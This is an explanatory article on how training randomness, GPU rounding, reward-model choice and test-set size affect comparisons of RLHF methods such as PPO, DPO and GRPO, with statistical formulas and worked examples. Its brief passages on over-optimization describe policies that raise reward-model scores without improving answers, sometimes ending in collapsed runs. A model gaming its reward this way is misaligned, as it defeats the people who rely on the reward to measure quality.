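# Run-to-run variance and significance testing in RLHF comparisons at different model scales

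## Comparing alignment methods when every training run comes out differently

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants, and a paper that introduces one usually reports higher scores for it than for older methods. But training is partly random, so running the same method twice on the same data generally produces different models with different scores.

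Suppose researchers train one model with method A and one with method B, and the models score 54 and 52 on a test. If they trained both again with the same settings, A might score 51 and B 53, reversing the ranking. To interpret the two-point gap, the researchers need to know how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same method, and they can't estimate that from one run of each.

Single runs remain common because training is expensive. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) wrote that an ideal comparison would repeat the whole training pipeline many times, varying the data sample, initial weights and settings each time, but that this is prohibitively expensive and researchers cut corners. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) cites limited compute and money as the reason for not repeating any configuration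 with several seeds. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a relative of RLHF that uses a program to check each answer instead of a learned model of human preference.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained agents to operate websites through screenshots, which is not RLHF. On one task, five runs of the same procedure gave the right action on 22%, 100%, 78%, 78% and 78% of nine held-out screens. They estimated that if other studies' runs varied as much, a single-run improvement of the size published in their field would point in the wrong direction about a third of the time.

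### How RLHF trains a model

Lambert (2025) explains the three steps of the classic pipeline at textbook length in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) fully document a small example in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, where they trained models to summarise Reddit posts.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a model that has learned to predict the next word of general text and train it further on demonstrations of the task, here summaries written by people.

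Next comes the reward model. People see two outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second network then learns to give each output a score, r, such that the difference between two scores predicts the human choice. For a prompt x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance, and a 2-point lead to about 88%. Huang and colleagues built this network by adding a new output layer, with random starting weights, to the SFT model.

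In the reinforcement learning step, the SFT model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restrains how far each update moves the model. The quantity that PPO maximises includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

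Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, and π₀ is the probability that the SFT model gave it. The logarithm, averaged over the model's outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the model closer to the SFT model. Lambert explains that the penalty is meant to prevent over-optimization. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a model trained without the penalty can raise its score without improving its answers.

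This pipeline is heavy. It typically holds three or four models in memory and generates fresh text throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains on the preference pairs directly and skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. The penalised objective above has a known best solution, in which the ideal model gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Solving that for r expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The preference formula uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise:

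loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

DPO's formula still includes the starting model π₀, but restrains the trained model only implicitly. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave a toy case where this restraint fails in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* The starting model gives two outputs a probability of 0.5 each and a third output zero, and the data contain a single preference, for output one over output two. DPO's loss is minimized whenever output two has probability zero, so DPO may end up putting 90% of the probability on output three, which nobody rated. PPO cannot do this because its penalty rules out anything the starting model would never produce.

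Five other names recur in comparisons of methods:

- SimPO drops the starting model from the loss and uses the average log-probability per token of an output as its reward, with a target margin between the two outputs.
- KTO learns from single outputs with a good or bad label, so it needs no pairs.
- IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin, to limit overfitting to the preference data.
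- ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and so merges the two stages, again without a reference to the starting model.
- GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the group's average.

RLHF here covers the direct methods as well as PPO. GRPO can use a learned reward model or a program that checks answers, and the second use is called RLVR. Many of the studies that repeat their training runs are RLVR studies, so how far their numbers carry over to training on preferences has to be judged case by case.

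### Runs, seeds and scores

A run is one complete execution of a method, ending in one trained model. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during the run. *WinDOM* (2026) describes a GRPO project that trained a model to locate elements on a screen. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts were used for training, their order, and the outputs the model sampled while learning. The initial weights were identical across runs, and the final test involved no randomness. The highest and lowest accuracies from three seeds differed by 0.9 percentage points on the project's own test set.

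Variance and standard deviation measure that spread. Suppose three runs of method A score 54, 50 and 52. Their mean is 52, and they differ from it by 2, −2 and 0 points. The variance is the sum of the squared differences divided by one less than the number of runs, which is 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 2 points, and is in the same units as the test scores. The standard error, which measures uncertainty in the mean, is a different quantity. The original lead of 54 over 52 is therefore no larger than one standard deviation of A's own results.

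Scores come in two main forms. Benchmark accuracy is the percentage of test questions that a model answers correctly. Win rate suits tasks with no single right answer. A judge, often another language model, picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the tested model's output. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare their models' summaries with the human-written ones, for four training seeds at each of three model sizes. A win rate depends on the judge and the competing outputs, so 60% against one set of reference texts isn't comparable with 60% against another.

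### Three claims that look alike

"A beats B" can mean that this trained model is better than that one, that A is better on average over runs, or that A is better across tasks and model sizes. Papers often slide from one to another. The difference is easier to see if a score is split into parts:

score = the method's average in this setting + this run's deviation + test error

Adding test questions reduces the error that comes from using a limited test set, but it doesn't change how far a particular run falls from the method's average. Averaging over more training runs reduces the effect of that deviation. Neither shows whether the method's average would be similar on another task or with another base model.

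*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) gives two examples of why the distinction between a classifier and a learning algorithm matters in practice. A company that builds an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and ships it, so it needs the best classifier it can find. A company that sells an email program whose junk filter learns from each user's mail needs the best learning algorithm, because the program will train a new filter for every customer.

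A claim about two finished models needs only one training run of each. Both sets of weights are fixed, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the test. More questions reduce it, as do more sampled answers per question if the models answer with some randomness. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise argues that a single seed can be defensible when the experimenter can bound a measurement's variation from within one trial, but not for a difference between training runs. Developers who are about to release a model also have good reason to care about the particular model. Lambert advises them to train the best few configurations with several seeds, since a lucky run is a real gain for whoever deploys it, though others can't expect the same gain from the same method.

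A claim about a method's average performance over runs needs more training runs, and adding test questions cannot replace them. The clearest demonstration predates RLHF on language models. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained one neural network design for labelling words in text 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the random seed. They assigned half the models to "approach A" and half to an identical "approach Ã", then compared pairs with a standard significance test at the 5% level. A sound procedure for comparing methods would find a difference in about 5% of pairs, but theirs found a difference in 10.7% to 34.5% of pairs, depending on the task. When they compared the best of 50 runs from each side, chosen by performance on separate development data, the rate was still between 9% and 29%. The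 test was valid for comparing two trained models, which often did differ, but those differences did not justify concluding that the methods differed.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, which is a single trained model, from the procedure used to train it. The team pretrained BERT, an earlier language model, 25 times so that others could study the procedure. They treat the choice of seed and the choice of test items as separate sources of uncertainty.

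*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a small preference-training experiment that used DPO to compare two ways of choosing training prompts: by how much a panel of judge models disagreed about them, or at random. Both versions were trained with the same three seeds, and the disagreement version led by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 on the judge's scale. Each model answered 120 prompts, but the experiment has three independent results rather than 360, because the prompts in one run share a trained model and a lucky run can raise many of their scores together. One of the three results is close to zero. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), an RLVR study, also used the same three seeds to train GRPO and a rival method. At 1.5 billion parameters, the rival led by a more consistent 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, though three runs are still few.

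To support the claim that a method is better across tasks and model sizes, researchers need to repeat the comparison in different settings. Dietterich called the question of which method is better across new domains perhaps the most fundamental and difficult one in machine learning. Extra seeds don't help much once the result in each setting is clear. *The Illusion of Diversity* repeated its comparison at 7 billion parameters and found leads of 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points, which is evidence about two model sizes, but only for mathematics. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) ran its alignment methods, including GRPO, PPO and DPO, over five seeds, a respectable number for preference training. Its experiments pair one base model with a safety dataset and another with a summarisation dataset. This provides two settings for testing a general claim, and because the model and dataset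 change together, either could cause a difference between the two.

Early papers comparing DPO and PPO had conflicting results. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported that DPO matched or outperformed existing methods, including those based on PPO. Xu and colleagues reported that PPO beat DPO in every experiment they ran, from dialogue to programming. Differences in tasks, base models and care in tuning could explain some of the disagreement, as could chance variation between training runs.

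### A worked case: Li's comparison on Qwen models

Li (March 2026) is a useful running example because it compared many methods in one code base and reported the score for each seed. The study comprises about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5, an open family of language models, at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. The core compares eight algorithms, and a further set of 100 runs covers 20 variants of DPO at 1.5B with five seeds each. The main test is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Some of the per-seed scores come from reruns after Li found a bug that had left many seeds with no effect. At 1.5B, IPO scored 52.54, 52.16 and 52.01, and KTO scored 51.33, 53.22 and 48.90. IPO has the higher mean, but a researcher who trained each method once and happened to use KTO's second seed would have reported that KTO wins. The study uses one model family, and its preference pairs were generated by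 the model itself, with no human data, so the results concern preference methods more than human preferences. Arithmetic accuracy is also a narrow measure of alignment, and the reinforcement learning runs stop at 1.5B. The 7B runs trained only small added matrices (LoRA), while the core runs at smaller sizes updated every weight, which makes the ranking changes Li found between sizes harder to interpret.

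## How randomness enters an RLHF training run

A training program makes its random choices with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. These choices affect different things at each stage of training, and the resulting differences carry over to later stages.

### What the seed changes at each stage

In supervised fine-tuning, the seed mostly sets the order of the examples. The weights change after every small batch, so a new order leads to different weights even though the examples stay the same. The seed can also set some starting weights. For example, LoRA adds pairs of small matrices, called adapters, and in the standard recipe one matrix of each pair starts at random values and the other at zero.

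Some setups also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. Huang and colleagues turned it off throughout their summarisation pipeline because PPO compares the probabilities that two versions of the model give to the same text, and dropout would make those differ even if the weights were the same.

Fine-tuning has few sources of randomness, but their effects can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any tested change to the data or recipe. The share of responses that lacked the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, yet every run reasoned in Greek. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the study leaves open whether this design amplifies the variation.

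The seed sets the starting weights of the reward model's new output layer and the order of the preference pairs in training. Huang and colleagues drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The standard deviation is about 0.02 for d = 2,048. Only this layer starts at random, but training adjusts the whole network, so two reward models tend to end up with different weights in every layer, as *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) points out. That study also made its reward models more diverse by training each one on a different sample of the data, in which every comparison appeared either twice or not at all.

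In the reinforcement learning step, the seed sets the order of the prompts and, more importantly, the text that the model generates. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Every PPO run by Huang and colleagues generated a million summaries of 53 tokens each from 116,722 Reddit posts, so PPO learned from text produced by 53 million random draws.

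In DPO, the seed controls the order of the preference pairs and, with LoRA, the adapters' starting weights.

### Rounding errors under a fixed seed

Two runs with the same seed, code and data can still produce different models. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. Training and text generation consist largely of long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into pieces and recombines.

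Batching is a more important cause of randomness than the order in which parallel calculations finish. A server processes several requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits its sums. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch while one user's result depends on which other requests arrived at the same moment. Splitting a model over a different number of GPUs also changes the results, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). Unpredictable finishing order is a common explanation, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits every time.

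These errors are tiny, but text generation can magnify them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that when two candidates for the next token have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. The rest of the text then continues from a different word. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes earlier measurements of this effect under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, so the seed has no effect. In those measurements, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition varied by up to 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size.

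Reward models' scores can also change with batch size. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* tested one reward model on 985 prompts with two answers each. The model scored the preferred answer higher on 76.4%, 77.1% and 77.6% of prompts at batch sizes of 1, 5 and 20, respectively. So during training, an output's reward can depend slightly on which other outputs the reward model scores in the same batch.

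Reinforcement learning also tends to use one program to generate text and another to compute the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. PPO's formula relies on those probabilities. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that when they disagree, training optimises a different objective from the one the researchers wrote down.

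Engineers can now remove much of this noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two independent training runs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with identical curves. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) makes the generating and training programs produce bitwise identical results, and DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. One set of routines for this purpose slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide for the reinforcement learning library verl, explains that agents calling outside tools over several turns still cannot be fully deterministic, because the tools' response times and the order in which requests reach the server both vary.

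*LODESTAR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to help a fixed language model choose between answers, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Changing the seed for the training data across three runs gave a standard deviation of 0.0054, while repeating one run with the same data file changed its score by 0.0010. The seed seems to matter more here than the noise that remains when the data is fixed, but the comparison is rough and relies on a single repeat.

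Determinism helps with debugging but doesn't reduce seed variance. Researchers can repeat the run for seed 1 exactly, but seed 2 still gives a different model, and ten exact repeats of seed 1 give no more information about seed variance than one run. *What Broke & Why* adds that when an old result fails to reproduce, researchers should suspect a changed library or script before the seed.

### How small differences grow

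*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of a network's initial weights can lead to a very different final model. Neural network training in general has this sensitivity. Online reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop, because the model learns from text it has just generated.

Two PPO runs that start from the same model can diverge because they sample different outputs early on. For example, the model in run 1 might happen to phrase a summary as a question and get a high score from the reward model. PPO would make that phrasing more likely, so the next batch would contain more questions for PPO to reinforce. Run 2 might happen to sample no questions early on and settle into another style. After a few hundred updates, the runs would differ in their training data as well as their weights. Rounding errors can start the same process. vLLM's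 *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes reinforcement learning as amplifying tiny numerical mismatches into unstable training.

DPO lacks this loop because its preference pairs are fixed before training begins. Every run uses the same pairs, so a run's drift doesn't change what the model learns from next. Variants that generate new pairs during training, such as online DPO, bring the loop back.

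There is reason to expect more variation from online methods, but other factors may offset it. The KL penalty pulls every run towards the same starting model, and two models can differ in style yet score the same. The evidence is mixed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training sequences on three models with three seeds each. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on subsequent GRPO training depended on the model and the measure. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained 1.5B models with three seeds per method. Scores for SGRPO, an online method based on GRPO, had a range of 1.1 points, compared with 0.5 for IPO, 1.4 for DPO, 4.2 for SimPO and 4.3 for KTO, all offline methods. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the online method was clearly not the least stable here.

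Variation between online runs can reverse the direction of an effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured how much the models' behaviour depended on their stated reasoning. With a reward for accuracy, the three seeds gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, each statistically significant when tested within its own run.

Reinforcement learning researchers knew about run-to-run variance before RLHF became common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms.

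### Policies that share a reward model

The spread in results across runs reflects only the randomness in the stages that researchers repeat. Training a reward model takes time, so a team may train one and use it for all its PPO runs. Those runs differ in prompt order and sampled text but use the same reward model. If it overrates long answers, the trained models will probably all learn to write long answers, and the spread between them won't reveal the bias.

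Statisticians call such data nested, because each run belongs to one reward model. The variance of a score S then has two parts:

total variance = variance between reward models + average variance within a reward model

Var(S) = Var( E[S | r] ) + E[ Var(S | r) ]

Here E[S | r] is the average score over all possible runs with reward model r. In an invented example, a team trains three reward models and uses each for three PPO runs, with these win rates in per cent:

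| Reward model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 52 | 54 |
| C | 59 | 56 | 56 | 57 |

The variance within each reward model is 3. The three means have a variance of 9, but this includes an estimated 3/3 = 1 from variation within reward models, because each mean averages three runs. Subtracting that leaves a variance of 8 between reward models. The estimated total variance is 8 + 3 = 11, a standard deviation of 3.3 points. A team that had trained only reward model A would have reported a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

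Additional PPO runs with the same reward model don't fix this. With m reward models and k runs for each, the variance of the overall average is:

8/m + 3/(m · k)

Nine PPO runs with one reward model give a variance of 8.3, three runs with each of three reward models give 3, and nine runs, each with its own reward model, give 1.2. All three designs use nine PPO runs, but the last requires eight more reward models than the first.

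If two methods use the same reward model, part of its influence cancels in the comparison, since a good reward model probably helps both. The result may still depend on that reward model, especially if one method exploits its errors more than the other. This cancellation doesn't occur when PPO is compared with DPO, because DPO has no separate reward model.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO, an unusually large number of repeats. All 80 learned from the same reward, the average of ten scorers, so the spread in their results leaves out variation between reward models. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents for machine learning work with three reinforcement learning seeds, all starting from one fine-tuned model. Its spread leaves out variation from fine-tuning, and the paper accurately labels it as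 variability from the reinforcement learning stage. Huang and colleagues used four seeds for all three stages, so their spread covers the whole pipeline after pretraining, though it can't show which stage contributed most.

### How much reward models disagree

Reward models trained on the same data can look nearly interchangeable on ordinary test data. If they were interchangeable in general, the between-model part would hardly matter. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, then trained five reward models from each, again changing only the seed. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models for Reddit summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4% with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

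Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed when they scored new outputs. When two of them were used to pick the best of 16 outputs, their choices differed more than half the time, at every model size. Disagreement also grew during PPO training, particularly under a weak KL penalty, as the policy moved away from the reward models' training data. Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often. Teams usually build all their reward models on one pretrained model, so even a team that retrains its reward model for every run would miss some of this variation.

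Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, compared the scores that ten reward models gave to the same answers on a scale from 1 to 20. Some disagreement is harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change which answers it prefers. Subtracting the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score removes such constants. For chat prompts, this reduced the average variance between models from 4.2 to 2.4, so a large part of the disagreement was real. For reasoning prompts, it reduced the variance from 4.7 to 0.09.

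The ten reward models may not be fully independent. The group's 2025 paper, whose median variances also start at 3.81, describes ten output layers on one shared network. The researchers trained the network with a single output layer, then froze the network and trained nine more output layers alongside the first. Ten reward models with separately trained networks might disagree by a different amount.

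### Seeds that do nothing

A seed affects a run only if the program passes it to the component that makes the random choices. Li found that the supervised and offline runs had not done this. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the data, uses seed 0 unless the program supplies another, and Li's framework did not supply one. The core runs up to 3B had no new weights to initialise, so data order should have been their main source of variation. Because the seed did not change the order, runs that differed only in seed were identical. For example, DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456.

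Readers can easily mistake copies of the same run for stable results. Li's main results still show a spread of 0.0 for several methods at 0.5B and 7B. At 7B, SimPO has 85.82 ± 0.0 and DPO has 83.85 ± 0.0. The real spread is unknown, but a reader who took these figures at face value would conclude that chance could not explain the two-point gap.

Li repaired the framework so that the seed reached the sampler, then retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each:

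| Method | Before the repair | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 |

The ranking by mean score stayed the same, but the gaps changed, with KTO's lead over DPO growing from 0.5 to 2.1 points. DPO and SimPO each scored higher in the original run than in any of their three new ones, so either the original data order happened to favor both or something else changed between the two sets of runs.

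Problems remain at other sizes and in the larger set of DPO variants. At 3B, the seed-42 scores of DPO and SimPO after the repair equal the old scores exactly (16.45 and 6.90), although the repair should have changed the data order. These may be the old runs. The 7B runs used LoRA, whose adapters normally start from random weights, so the sampler alone can't explain their identical scores. Presumably the adapters also started from the same weights every time. Among the 20 DPO variants, 12 had final losses that matched to the last digit across all five seeds, yet Li's results list a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for every variant. Matching losses strongly suggest identical models, which should get identical scores under the greedy decoding used in the test, so it's hard to see how both figures could describe the same runs.

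Researchers can catch most such bugs by training for a few steps with two different seeds and comparing the losses to the last digit, or comparing hashes of the weights (short fingerprints that change if any bit changes). If everything matches, the seed isn't reaching the training. A mismatch is less conclusive because rounding errors alone can cause one, so it helps to check that the first few batches contain different examples too. Test scores are a poor substitute because different models can get the same score, as Li's SFT and DPO models at 0.5B did (both 33.97%).

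### Runs that collapse

A mean and standard deviation describe runs well when the scores cluster around a middle value. With some methods, though, runs tend either to work or to fail. Suppose three runs have win rates of 60, 62 and 16. Their mean is 46 and their standard deviation is 26, but no run scored near 46, and the range within two standard deviations of the mean is −6 to 98. Such results come from a distribution with two peaks, one for successful runs and one for failures.

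Huang and colleagues saw failures of this kind in two of their 1B PPO runs. Both policies drifted far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They earned higher values of the training objective, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the output was whole sentences without spaces between the words. A plausible explanation is the feedback loop, in which a policy finds a kind of output that the reward model overrates, produces more of it, and is reinforced further by PPO. The failures could not have been detected from the reward curve alone, because the failed runs had high rewards.

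For such methods, the failure rate and the average score of the successful runs are more informative than the overall mean. In the invented case, one run in three failed and the others averaged 61. Researchers need to define failure before they see the results, or they may be tempted to discard any run that hurts their method. Three runs are too few to show much about how often a method fails. A method that collapses half the time will get through three runs without a collapse one time in eight, and one that collapses a fifth of the time will do so about half the time.

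## Noise added by the evaluation

Even after training has fixed a model's weights, its score still depends on chance. The test contains only a sample of the possible questions. The model usually samples its answers too, so it can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. A win rate also depends on a judge's choice of the better output, which can change when the comparison is repeated. This noise can hide a real difference between methods or look like one, and papers sometimes present it as if it were variation between training runs.

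### The standard error of an accuracy

Accuracy is an average of ones and zeros, one for each item (a question or prompt). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar items. The true accuracy p is what the model would score on that whole population. A random item then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and its variance is:

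p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error (SE) is the square root of the result:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

| Items | A test of this size | SE at 50% accuracy | SE at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 9.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 500 | MATH-500 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,319 | GSM8K | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |

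A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. At 50% accuracy, the interval is ±18 percentage points for 30 items, ±4.4 for 500 and ±2.7 for 1,319. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

Item sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing a model on a limited sample of questions, and it exists even if the model gives the same answer every time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since the standard error of each score is 5 points. The error stops mattering only when the test covers everything of interest, as with a driving theory exam whose questions are all published.

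### Very small tests

The ±1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 items with known true accuracies and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The rate was lower for smaller tests, and bootstrapping, which redraws items from the test with replacement, didn't fix the problem.

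The failure is easiest to see at the extremes. A model that gets 30 out of 30 has an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single accuracy. One is the Wilson interval, where p̂ is the observed accuracy and z is 1.96:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

When a model answers 30 of 30 questions correctly, the 95% Wilson score interval for its accuracy runs from 88.6% to 100%. A Bayesian method gives nearly the same range. It treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test, so afterward the plausible values follow a Beta(1 + correct, 1 + wrong) distribution. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 88.8% to 99.9%.

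Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models for grouped items and for comparing two models on the same small test. The Bayesian models had the best coverage in their simulations, but the main simulations favoured them somewhat by drawing the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. When they changed the distribution, Bayesian coverage was generally still no worse than that of the CLT. Miller's formulas are meant for tests with many questions, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

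### Items that come in groups

Tests often contain several questions about one passage, or one problem in several languages. A model that misreads the passage may miss all of its questions, so each one adds less information than an independent item would. Miller's clustered standard error adds the shared part:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different items in the same group, s̄ is the overall mean, and the sum covers all such pairs, counted in both orders. If scores within groups are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If scores within each group always match, each group counts as a single item.

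Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, against 0.44 from the simple formula. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew many 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school arithmetic problems from templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points across tests when every problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when each test used ten variants of each of ten templates. Simple 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

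Under a standard approximation, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in a group. With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ and m = 10, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Clustered methods also need a fair number of groups. With ten templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%.

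### Several answers to each item

When a model samples its answers, its score on an item varies around that item's own success rate. Miller splits the variance accordingly. With k answers to each of n items:

variance of the score = ( V_item + V_answer / k ) / n

V_item is the variance of success rates between items, and V_answer is the average variance of answers to the same item. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V_item is 1/12 and V_answer is 1/6. With one answer per item, they add up to 1/4, which equals p(1 − p) at 50% accuracy. The p(1 − p) formula therefore already includes the noise from sampling answers, and adding a separate allowance would count it twice.

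In this example, two answers per item reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because V_item remains. Repeated answers may help less on real tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same items of a code benchmark, depending on the model. By the same reasoning, repeated answers could remove at most 41% of the variance for one model and 5% for another. Researchers who sample four answers to each of 500 questions can't use n = 2,000 in the simple formula, because the four answers to a question aren't independent.

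Using greedy decoding instead of sampling removes the answer noise, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance. On a true-or-false test with success rates spread evenly as before, greedy decoding turns every item with a success rate above one half into a certain success and every other item into a certain failure. V_answer falls to zero but V_item rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Wang saw something similar on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test. Differences between models had about the same total noise at a low and a high sampling temperature, but at the low temperature most of it came from the items. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, researchers can use the probability that the model gives to the correct option as the score, which removes answer noise without raising V_item.

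### Pairing two models on the same items

If two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and affects the gap much less. Researchers can take advantage of this by computing the difference d between the models' scores on each item and then the standard error of the average difference:

SE(paired) = √( variance of d / n )

When two models are scored on the same items, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B), where r is the correlation between the models' item scores.

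In an invented example, two models answer 500 questions and score 54% and 52%:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 230 | 40 |
| A wrong | 30 | 200 |

If we ignore the pairing, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of about 3.2. With pairing, we use d, A's score minus B's on each item, which is 1 on 40 items, −1 on 30 and 0 on the other 430. The variance of d is 70/500 − 0.02² = 0.14, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the gap. Pairing therefore narrows the 95% interval for A's lead from 2 ± 6.2 points to 2 ± 3.3. The lead is still unclear because the interval includes zero, but a 4-point lead with the same amount of disagreement would be clear only with pairing.

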